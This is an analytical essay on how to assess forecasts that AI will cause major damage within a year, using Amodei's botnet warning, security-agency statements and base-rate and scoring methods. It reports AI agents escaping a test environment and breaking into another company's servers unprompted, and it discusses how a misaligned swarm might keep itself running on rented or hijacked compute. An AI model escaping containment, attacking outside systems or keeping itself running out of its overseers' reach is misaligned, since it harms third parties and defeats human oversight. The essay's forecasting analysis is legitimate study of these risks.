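# Forecasts of AI-Enabled Damage Within a Year: How to Assess Them

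## What a one-year warning claims and how to test it

Heads of AI companies, security agencies and researchers regularly warn that artificial intelligence will soon cause damage on an unprecedented scale, and many of them give it about a year. They are forecasting AI-enabled damage, meaning harm in which an AI system played a part that mattered, whether people misused the system or it acted on its own. Most of the warnings concern cyberattacks, while others concern biological attacks, elections or jobs. Unlike most claims about the risks of AI, a claim about the next twelve months can be checked a year later, but only if its author stated precisely enough what would happen.

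Suppose that in December 2026 the head of a security firm tells a conference, "Within a year, AI could power cyberattacks more damaging than anything we have ever seen." This forecast is too vague to test. Damage might mean money, deaths or days without electricity. AI arguably "powers" an attack even if a criminal only uses a chatbot to fix the spelling in a fraudulent email. And "could" is compatible with any probability above zero, so a year without such attacks would not prove the forecast wrong.

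A version that people could bet on might read:

> There is a 5% probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, at least one cyberattack in which an AI system found the security hole, wrote the malicious code or directed the intrusion will cause more than $10 billion in economic losses worldwide.

The event now includes a stated role for AI. It has to happen within a calendar year, which is the forecast's horizon. The threshold, the size of harm that counts, is $10 billion, because *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the cost of NotPetya at about that figure. NotPetya, a 2017 worm (malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself), is plausibly the costliest cyberattack so far. The 5% is a placeholder.

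The forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Estimates of the losses will differ, so the criteria might use the median of those that governments, insurers and academic researchers publish by the end of 2028. They should specify who may establish AI's role and whether a string of break-ins with the same code counts as one attack. They also need a default for missing evidence. If the default is "no, unless an agency or security firm shows that AI was involved", some real AI-enabled attacks will not be counted, because attackers rarely publish their methods.

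One real example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which ran from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. A "yes" required an attack that made substantial use of AI, disrupted critical infrastructure in one of nineteen listed countries, and was attributed to a state or state-linked group by a government, major security firm or similar body. Blocked attacks, pure espionage and precautionary shutdowns by defenders did not count. The final crowd forecast, drawn from 327 forecasts by 67 people, was 4%, and the event did not happen. The title suggests a much larger and rarer event than the criteria required. An outage of two hours or a loss above $1 million was enough for "significant disruption", and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled" or "AI-assisted" was enough to establish the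 role of AI.

### Four claims in one sentence

The security chief's sentence runs together four claims: that AI can carry out such an attack, that someone will use it so (or that a system will do it unprompted), that the damage will pass the threshold, and that the damage would not have happened without AI. A speaker can have excellent evidence for the ability and none at all for the rest. With invented figures, the probability shrinks like this:

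| Claim | Chance, if the claims above it hold | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | 80% | 80% |
| Someone uses it so | 50% | 40% |
| The damage passes $10 billion | 10% | 4% |
| It would not have happened without AI | 50% | 2% |

A listener who takes "AI can do this" to mean "this will happen" assigns the event a probability of 80% when it should be 4%. A speaker's wording often shows how far down the table their claim goes. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. This is a claim about ability. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally, which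 is a request for resolution criteria.

Each figure in the middle column is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if some stated condition does. Multiplying the figures is valid only if they are all conditional in this way. If whoever supplied the 10% had in mind an ordinary attacker with ordinary tools, the product will be too low. The number of attempts also matters. If each attack has only a 1% chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, but attackers launch fifty independent ones during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Long chains of multiplication can therefore also understate the risk, particularly when they follow only one route to disaster.

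Halstead and Righetti make their own estimate for worms using a similar chain: how capable the various attackers are, how willing they are to attack, and how much damage would follow. To isolate AI's contribution, they estimate the risk twice, once assuming AI improves no further and once assuming it has made a key step of the attack much easier. The difference is uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability, or in expected harm, due to AI.

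Measuring uplift is the only practical way to estimate the bottom row of the table, because nobody can observe 2027 without AI. If every attacker uses AI and its help doubles the yearly number of $10 billion attacks, half of those attacks would have happened anyway, though no investigator could tell which ones. This row also bears most directly on policy, because restricting AI can prevent only the attacks that depended on it.

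### Scenarios, hazards and base rates

A threat scenario is an account of how harm could come about, with no claim about how often it does. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. People confuse the two easily, because a detailed scenario feels likelier than a vague one, although every added detail is one more thing that has to go right for the attacker. (The term "threat model" adds to the muddle. In cybersecurity it usually means a description of the adversaries, attack paths and defences around some target; Halstead and Righetti use it for an account that also covers how large or likely the harm is.)

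The scenario in a warning can be far more severe than any recorded event. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed under GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, examines catastrophic cyberattacks on the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

A record with no events is weaker evidence than it looks, though. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to find which probabilities are compatible with a count of rare events. If each year is treated as an independent trial with the same chance of an event, twenty years without one give a 95% interval from zero to about 17% a year. That rules out a forecast that the event will probably happen next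 year, but not a forecast that gives it a 10% chance.

Any base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past events used to calculate it. Counting every computer worm gives a high rate, but mostly of events that caused small losses, while hardly any attacks have cost $10 billion or more. Either class can be appropriate if it matches the threshold in the forecast.

Public databases of AI harm seem to provide a count of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the best-known official one. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.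 It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* also distinguishes actual harm from potential harm, and treats risk as depending on both the probability of an event and its severity.

The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort about a thousand AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. A majority vote across the articles on an event can change its label. A forecast can itself become an entry. When the credit-reporting company Experian published its data-breach forecast for 2026, the monitor's software classified the news coverage as a hazard because the articles described plausible future harm but no actual case. The entry is titled *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026*.

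That is a sensible use of the definitions, but it makes the total useless as a base rate of harm. The roughly 19,660 entries the OECD listed in early December 2026 include both incidents and hazards. If executives issued more warnings and reporters covered them, the total could rise even if no one was harmed. A usable base rate would count only incidents above a fixed severity and correct for how much attention the press pays to AI.

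### From a yearly rate to a probability

Records yield rates, so many events per year, while a forecast needs a probability. Write λ for the average number of events per year and t for the number of years. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λt)

If we divide the period into n short slices, each has a λt/n chance of containing an event. The chance that no slice contains an event is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

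If a $10 billion attack happens once every twenty years on average, the annual rate λ is 0.05, and the chance of at least one attack is 4.9% in a single year and 39% in ten. The rate and the one-year probability are nearly equal for rare events but differ more as events become more common. An average of one event a year gives a 63% chance of at least one in any particular year, because some years have two or three and others have none. If AI tripled the rate from 0.05 to 0.15, the one-year chance would rise from 4.9% to 13.9%.

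The formula also works in reverse, converting a long-range forecast into a yearly probability. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to specialists, which is called expert elicitation when it follows a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, and to superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Counted from the start of 2026, that is a steady rate of about 0.04 a year, or just under 4% for any single year. The experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it came at all, would come by 2035. Multiplying the two medians, which is a rough method, gives about 31% over ten years, again just under 4% a year. Someone can therefore consistently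 believe that such an event is more likely than not by 2050 and very unlikely next year.

The formula assumes a constant rate and independent events, and both assumptions are doubtful here. People who warn about AI usually claim that the rate is about to rise, so the past λ is a starting point to adjust. Attacks also cluster. Halstead and Righetti recount that NotPetya and WannaCry, the two great worms of 2017, both relied on attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency and both came within two months of the leak. Counting them as independent events would overstate how much evidence the record contains.

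### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual way to grade a forecast once the year is over is the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. The event in RAND's question did not happen, so the crowd's 4% forecast scored 0.0016. A forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0, and a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. We can learn very little from these scores about which of the three forecasters understood cyberattacks best.

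Take an event with a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who always answers 0% scores 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. One who always answers 5% averages

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

The honest forecaster does better by 0.0025 per question on average, a margin so small that luck easily outweighs it. The naysayer gains 0.0025 on each question where nothing happens, while the honest forecaster gains 0.0975 on the rare question where something does. With one question a year, the naysayer is slightly more likely than not to still be ahead after thirteen years, because the chance that nothing happens in all that time is 0.95^13, or 51%.

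Serafini and colleagues give the mean and variance of such score differences, which we can use to calculate how long a fair test would take. For the two forecasters above, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.022 per question, nearly nine times its mean. The expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors after about 300 independent questions. For an event with a true chance of 1%, it takes about 1,600 questions.

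Seismologists have the same problem and partly solve it by dividing the map into thousands of cells and forecasting each one, whereas a yearly forecast of a worldwide cyber disaster has only one outcome to check. Even thousands of cells may not be enough. In one of Serafini and colleagues' examples, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and a rival forecast gives each a third of that chance. Any total from 2 to 12 earthquakes would not settle which forecast is better.

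The Brier score is also lenient towards forecasters who rule events out, which matters for warnings. If the true chance is below one half, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. *The problem with the Brier score* uses the example of a 10% chance, for which a forecast of 0% averages 0.10 and a forecast of 25% averages 0.1125 (lower is better), although most people would more readily forgive the 25%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, instead gives minus infinity to anyone who said 0% if the event then occurs. Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing between the two scores by how much harm overconfidence would do, and they lean towards the logarithmic score where a false all-clear could put lives at risk.

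Good calibration does not by itself make a forecast useful. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated but more useful. The second forecaster also has the better average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

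A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't show that a forecaster can predict disasters. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half the questions are coin-flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses at the coin-flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good at the coin-flips gets a better score, about 0.10.

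Asking hundreds of questions about AI-enabled damage at once, by country, sector and threshold, would help less than their number suggests. Paleka and colleagues point out that a single election can settle many political questions together, and that a contestant who bets everything on one outcome is more likely to rank first than one who reports honest probabilities. A single leak of attack code could likewise settle a whole year of cyber questions.

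## Public warnings from AI companies and security agencies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, issued the best-known one-year warning of 2026 in an essay on 12 September. Posts on X sharing the essay drew more than 70 million views within days, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on how frightening the botnet Amodei described would be. Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because an incident at OpenAI had alarmed him. In that incident, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

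Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worried that such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within 6–12 months through a "persistent" botnet, "potentially" doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The botnet warning, phrase by phrase

Amodei calls this a worry, which is weaker than an expectation. People sensibly worry about unlikely events when the damage could be large. A 1% chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion, enough to justify considerable caution. Amodei could have used the same wording whether he thought the probability was 1% or 40%.

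Amodei's warning about "such a swarm" is conditional. It applies to agents that are more capable than those of July but similarly misaligned, meaning that they tend to pursue goals their developers did not intend. He does not estimate how likely companies are to build such agents, and he wrote his essay to prevent that outcome.

Amodei uses the word "capable," which limits his claim to ability. He hedges the ability with "could" and the damage with "potentially." He would have been right if a swarm gained the ability in June 2027, even if it never used it.

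The 6–12 month period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so the warning is not yet due, and the lack of a takeover since September 2026 does not count against it. The lack of one by September 2027 would not settle the matter either, because the warning is a claim about ability, which someone would have to measure.

Much of this was missing from the news coverage. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on the same day that rogue swarms "could take over the internet in as little as six months". It omitted that Amodei had expressed this as a worry, his condition about misalignment and the word "capable". *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) put the potential damage at billions of dollars, but Amodei had written hundreds of billions. The headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei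 and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) continued with "something terrifying could happen in a matter of months", without naming an event.

Amodei may have a principled reason for not giving a number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The risk does depend on those choices, but that is a reason to give two probabilities, one if companies slow down as he asks and one if they do not. The difference between them would also show how much he thinks his proposal would reduce the risk.

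### Could a swarm take over the internet?

According to 字母榜, the 2016 botnet Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with German and Canadian police, acted against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. A botnet a hundred times the size of those four combined would still control only a small fraction of the many billions of devices connected to the internet.

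Numa Dhamani of iVerify, who asked what "take over" means operationally, also told Sabin that a single takeover is hard to picture because the internet runs on so many separate networks and technologies. This is a strong objection to the literal claim. An attack that works on one make of router usually fails on another, so a swarm would need many different attacks.

The objection is weaker against the damage figure, because an attacker can do enormous harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could cause trouble worldwide by breaking into a handful of companies whose software is widely used. In 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, as Ortutay recalls. The damage was widespread because many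 otherwise different networks ran the same software.

Still, Madduluri defended a smaller claim than Amodei's. He spoke of "many billions" in damage. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti also took the threat seriously, and spoke of "meaningful disruption". Neither described a botnet that keeps control of the internet. A bad update can stop millions of machines in a morning, but nobody controls them afterwards, and their owners can repair them.

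The cost of computing power is a separate difficulty. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but an AI swarm also needs models and computers to run them. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut it off. If it uses an open-source model, no provider can do that, but someone has to pay for the computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the smartest current models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them, so a swarm could not keep reappearing just anywhere.

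This isn't decisive, because a hijacked device doesn't have to run the AI model itself, which a security camera couldn't do. In an ordinary botnet, each device runs a small piece of malicious software that receives commands from a server elsewhere, and a model could send those commands. The number of agents needed is probably not the obstacle. If one agent could manage a thousand devices, which is an invented ratio, a botnet of 3 million devices would need 3,000 agents. According to TechInformed, independent investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without authorisation during the July incident.

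Part of the objection still stands, because the agents have to run somewhere and whoever owns the hardware can switch them off. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, told Ortutay how a system might get around this. It could rent computing power from a cloud company that did not know what it was hosting, then hack more hardware or find money to pay for it. But a cloud company can close an account once it learns what is running there. Whether agents would be "persistent", as Amodei warned, therefore depends on whether they could keep finding new computing power faster than defenders found and removed them. Thickstun said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems, which researchers can test.

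The critics also complained that Amodei did not explain how his scenario would come about. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and told Sabin that anyone can invent such plots if they never have to show how to get from the concept to reality. The complaint is fair, because Amodei starts with the July incident and ends with a botnet across the internet, but does not explain how the agents would spread, survive attempts to remove them or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He may have left out the details on purpose, since they would also help attackers, but without them readers have to take his conclusion on trust.

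Researchers also dispute what the July incident showed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Ortutay that the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the security of their test environments was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the break-in on negligence. Sabin adds that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off.

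A stronger swarm could still be dangerous, since an agent that seizes computers because its training rewarded results does as much damage as one with its own agenda. But Amodei's warning also seems to depend on a similar lapse in containment, and companies can probably tighten a test environment faster than they can solve misalignment. Amodei responds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, lapses are too common to assume they won't happen again.

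A literal takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 is therefore very unlikely. The objections are much weaker against the possibility of a swarm that causes several billion dollars in damage through widely shared software. Such an attack would be among the worst cyberattacks on record.

### What Amodei knows and what Anthropic gains

Amodei sees models and incidents that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously. But this knowledge is mostly about what AI can do. People who protect networks for a living probably know more about whether an attack would get past defenders, how quickly they would clean it up and how much it would cost. Of the five whom Sabin quotes, two found the danger plausible and three doubted it. All five work for organisations that sell security software, services or training, so a commercial interest in frightening customers does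 not explain why they disagreed.

Agreement from other insiders adds less support than it seems to. Jacob Coxon, whom Ma pairs with Amodei, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's warning is more credible because Coxon no longer speaks for the company, but two people from the same company will have drawn on much of the same evidence.

Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed with Amodei on a slower pace, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsing a slower pace and the idea of independent evaluators inside AI companies, with no mention of botnets. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and argued that a slower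 pace would give China an advantage. These positions are weak evidence about how many routers an AI system could hijack, because people can hold any of them without having an opinion on that question.

Anthropic has something to gain from warnings, because calling an AI model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI and, as the Free Press Journal reported, pointed to Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as proof that cyber risks were no longer theoretical. New rules might also favor large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals can. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

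In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar case about an earlier essay, in which Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two but wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency requirements. Governments move slowly, so someone who believed that timeline should have asked for more. Amodei did ask for more in September, which answers part of the criticism.

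Both arguments treat behaviour as evidence of belief. Someone who thought an internet takeover within a year was likely would be unlikely to spend that year preparing a share sale, but someone who gave it a probability of 1% or 5% could reasonably warn the public and carry on with business. Amodei could also think the risk is high and carry on because others would build the technology anyway, and the essay includes a similar argument. Anthropic's conduct is therefore weak evidence that Amodei's probability is low.

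Warning about danger can also hurt an AI company's business. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Parekh says the interruption lasted twenty days. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings led to the order, but a company that persuades officials its products are dangerous risks such restrictions. Amodei writes in the November essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead over competitors, for its mission.

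Amodei has conflicting interests, so it makes sense to discount his claims most when nobody else can check them, as with the speed of progress inside Anthropic, and least when outsiders have examined the same facts, as with the July incident.

### "Months, not years"

Security agencies don't sell AI models, and some have sources that companies lack. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies anticipated that frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

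It is unclear what the Five Eyes agencies expected to happen within months. The sentence before their timeline is about the abilities of models, so they probably meant that those abilities would arrive soon. They later use the phrase for something else, writing that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's restricted models would become broadly available within the year. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) applied the timeline to attacks, which can't be right because the agencies also wrote that adversaries were already using AI.

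CyberScoop's version is the easiest to check. In June 2027, someone could use the same hacking tests to compare the publicly available models with the restricted models of June 2026. But the agencies did not commit themselves to that version. They gave no probability or level of damage, and CyberScoop noted that they cited no classified sources or methods for the timeline. The six intelligence and security chiefs may well have secret evidence, but nothing in their statement depends on it.

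Security agencies also have an incentive to warn too often, because the public blames them for attacks they failed to foresee but rarely for false alarms. In this case a false alarm would do little harm, since the agencies asked for measures that they themselves call "not new": faster security updates, fewer systems exposed to the internet, replacing unsupported software, tighter control over who can log in, and rehearsed plans for a breach. Most organisations should do these things even if AI makes no further progress. A warning that leads to such advice can be useful even if the predicted damage has only a few per cent chance of happening, whereas a request to slow down an entire industry needs a better-supported estimate.

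Two months later, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* dates the letter to 27 August 2026 and lists the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The signatories wrote that AI-enabled attacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were at risk.

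The signatories made a much weaker claim than Amodei, but with much more confidence. They wrote "will" where Amodei wrote "could be capable of", but they didn't state how large the increase in attacks would be. If security firms recorded 50% more AI-enabled attacks by the spring, and every one of them failed, the signatories could still fairly say that attacks had become more widespread. On actual damage, they wrote only that services were "at risk", which was already true of hospitals and water plants before chatbots existed. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, made this stronger, reporting that attacks would escalate until they put critical public services at "severe risk".

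The letter is also partly optimistic. The "limited window" in its opening sentence is a period in which defenders can use AI to repair old weaknesses before attackers exploit them. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in a separate essay, *The Defender's Window*, that the internet could become more secure than ever if companies act decisively. He adds that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since released open-weight models with similar abilities, which anyone can download and run. These releases support the letter's urgency and weaken Lee's hope that commercial providers could slow a swarm.

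Many of the letter's signatories would profit if people followed their advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) describes them as technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors. The signatories urged every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority, governments to pay for more of it, and AI companies to give defenders access to capable models. Security vendors and AI companies sell these defences and models. The signatories also called on AI companies to provide significant funding for poorer organisations, which would cost the AI companies money, but TechInformed noted that the letter contained no deadlines or binding commitments. Banks and insurers are more persuasive signatories because they bear losses from cyberattacks and have less to sell.

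Former officials have been even more certain, but have not given a date. In February 2026, seven former senior officials and security experts described their worst fears in Axios' *The Big One*. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of an attack on an unprecedented scale, "I think it's going to happen, that's assured." He wondered whether it would take one year or five, and said nobody knew.

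Hayden could be equally sure that an attack like this will happen eventually whether the chance of one in the next year is high or low. If such attacks happen at a steady average of one a year, the chance of at least one in the next twelve months is 63%. At one every five years, it is 18%. If "we just don't know" allows for an average wait of twenty years, it is about 5%.

The experts also had different events in mind. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or a single industry, because an attacker would have no reason to use up its best weapons on everything at once. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state already inside another country's food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. Others thought that a series of smaller attacks could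 do as much harm as one big one. The seven experts were therefore not all making the same prediction. Mandia's reasoning is also a reason to doubt that any attacker with a purpose would attack the whole internet, though it doesn't apply to Amodei's misaligned swarm, which might not be saving weapons for later.

### The NCSC's probabilities

One security agency has published its forecasts with probabilities attached. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, released the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Its analysts choose their words from a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, which all British intelligence assessment uses. The government sets out the scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

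| Phrase | Probability | An NCSC judgement about the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
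| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar tools |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly by improving existing methods |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, and threats become more frequent and intense |

Analysts use words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The yardstick fixes what the words mean. Without it, one reader might take "realistic possibility" to mean one chance in ten and another might take it to mean "probably". The British guidance also tells analysts to avoid wording that hints at a judgement without making one, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which is almost exactly the form of Amodei's warning.

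Analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability, as high, moderate or low, depending on how solid the basis for the estimate is. A forecaster might give 30% after years of good data or after one afternoon's reading, and a reader should expect the second estimate to change more. The NCSC published its assessment without confidence ratings, although it did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

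The NCSC is careful about probability but does not specify a level of damage. Its firmest judgement is that threats will become more frequent and intense, which would be correct whether they rose by 5% or tenfold. It also forecasts that critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag. Scoring that forecast requires first deciding whether defences lagged, and systems can become more vulnerable without being attacked. The NCSC expects more attacks, mostly of familiar kinds, and does not forecast an unprecedented catastrophe.

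Some of the judgements are precise enough to test, and one outcome judged unlikely may already have happened. The NCSC considered it unlikely that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks would be developed by 2027 and wrote that skilled people would still need to be involved. Brockman describes the July 2026 incident as a group of agents autonomously penetrating the systems of two companies. Whether this counts depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC does not define. If it does count, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 (lower is better), compared with 0.09 if nothing of the kind had happened. A single result is little evidence of whether the agency's analysts are well calibrated.

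The yardstick is also poorly suited to disasters because "remote chance" covers every probability from one in a million to one in twenty. For an attack that would do $200 billion in damage, a 0.1% probability means an expected loss of $200 million, and a 5% probability means $10 billion. These call for very different responses, but an analyst following the yardstick would describe both probabilities as a "remote chance".

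### Two warnings as questions

Amodei's warning becomes testable if it is about an event. The hard part is to replace "taking over the entire internet" with something people can count. A question on the prediction market Manifold shows one way to do it. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* asks whether an AI system will spread by itself across the open internet like a computer virus before 2030. Fifty copies that lay permanently dormant would not count, and if one company owned 41 of 50 infected devices, the event would not count either, because at least ten have to belong to someone else. The rule about owners gives "open internet" a meaning that anyone can check. For Amodei's botnet, a question might read:

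> Between 12 September 2026 and 12 September 2027, will AI agents acting outside their operators' instructions control at least 10 million devices, belonging to at least 1,000 organisations in 20 countries, for seven days in a row and cause at least $200 billion in losses?

The period starts on the day of the essay so that a takeover in February 2027 would not count against Amodei. The threshold of ten million devices is about three times the combined size of the four botnets that the Justice Department moved against, but it is generous because it is far short of the entire internet. The seven days are a proxy for "persistent". The phrase about operators' instructions excludes criminals who direct a swarm themselves, because Amodei was writing about misaligned agents. A companion question could cover those criminals.

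The forecast needs more than one loss threshold, such as $1 billion, $10 billion (about the cost of NotPetya) and $200 billion, each with its own probability. Almost everyone expects losses to stay below $200 billion, so we would learn very little from that outcome alone, but Amodei and the critics might disagree about the lower thresholds.

The condition also needs a rule, because if AI companies slow down and their agents become better behaved, a quiet year might mean that the warning worked. One solution is to cancel the question unless, during the year, independent evaluators report at least one more incident in which agents more capable than those of July attacked outside systems unprompted. Forecasters would then be scored only under the conditions that worried Amodei.

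The August letter needs a different sort of question, because its signatories predicted an increase:

> Will ten named incident-response firms, using one definition throughout, record at least twice as many AI-enabled intrusions per thousand clients in the twelve months from 27 August 2026 as in the twelve months before?

The definition could be that AI wrote the attack code or directed the intrusion. Using the same firms and definition each time, and dividing by the number of clients, would keep the count from rising just because the press took more interest or the firms won more business. The signatories might not take "far more widespread" to mean "at least twice as many", but they would have to choose a threshold. The firms would also have to re-examine their older cases, since investigators who were not looking for AI in 2025 will have missed some of it.

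A further question could be about the number of AI-enabled attacks that interrupt a hospital, water utility or internet provider for at least a day, since the signatories named those services. The numbers may be small enough for an apparent doubling to happen by chance. If the true rate stayed at three a year, about 8% of years would still have six or more attacks. If it stayed at thirty, a year with sixty would almost never happen. The question should therefore set a minimum count for the second year, perhaps twenty.

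The signatories wrote that attacks "will" become far more widespread, which corresponds to a probability of at least 95% on the British yardstick. If they would give only a 60% chance of a "yes" on the question about intrusions, they should have written "probably".

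## Records of past cyber damage and the base rates they give

To estimate the probability of reaching each of those loss thresholds, a forecaster can start with how often losses that large have happened before. Halstead and Righetti do this for worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They count two that caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion), both in 2017.

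### Two worms in sixteen years

Two worms in about sixteen years is a rate of 0.125 a year, which Halstead and Righetti round to 13%. (The chance of at least one worm in a given year is slightly lower, about 12%.) Together the worms did $11 billion in damage, or roughly $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion a year.

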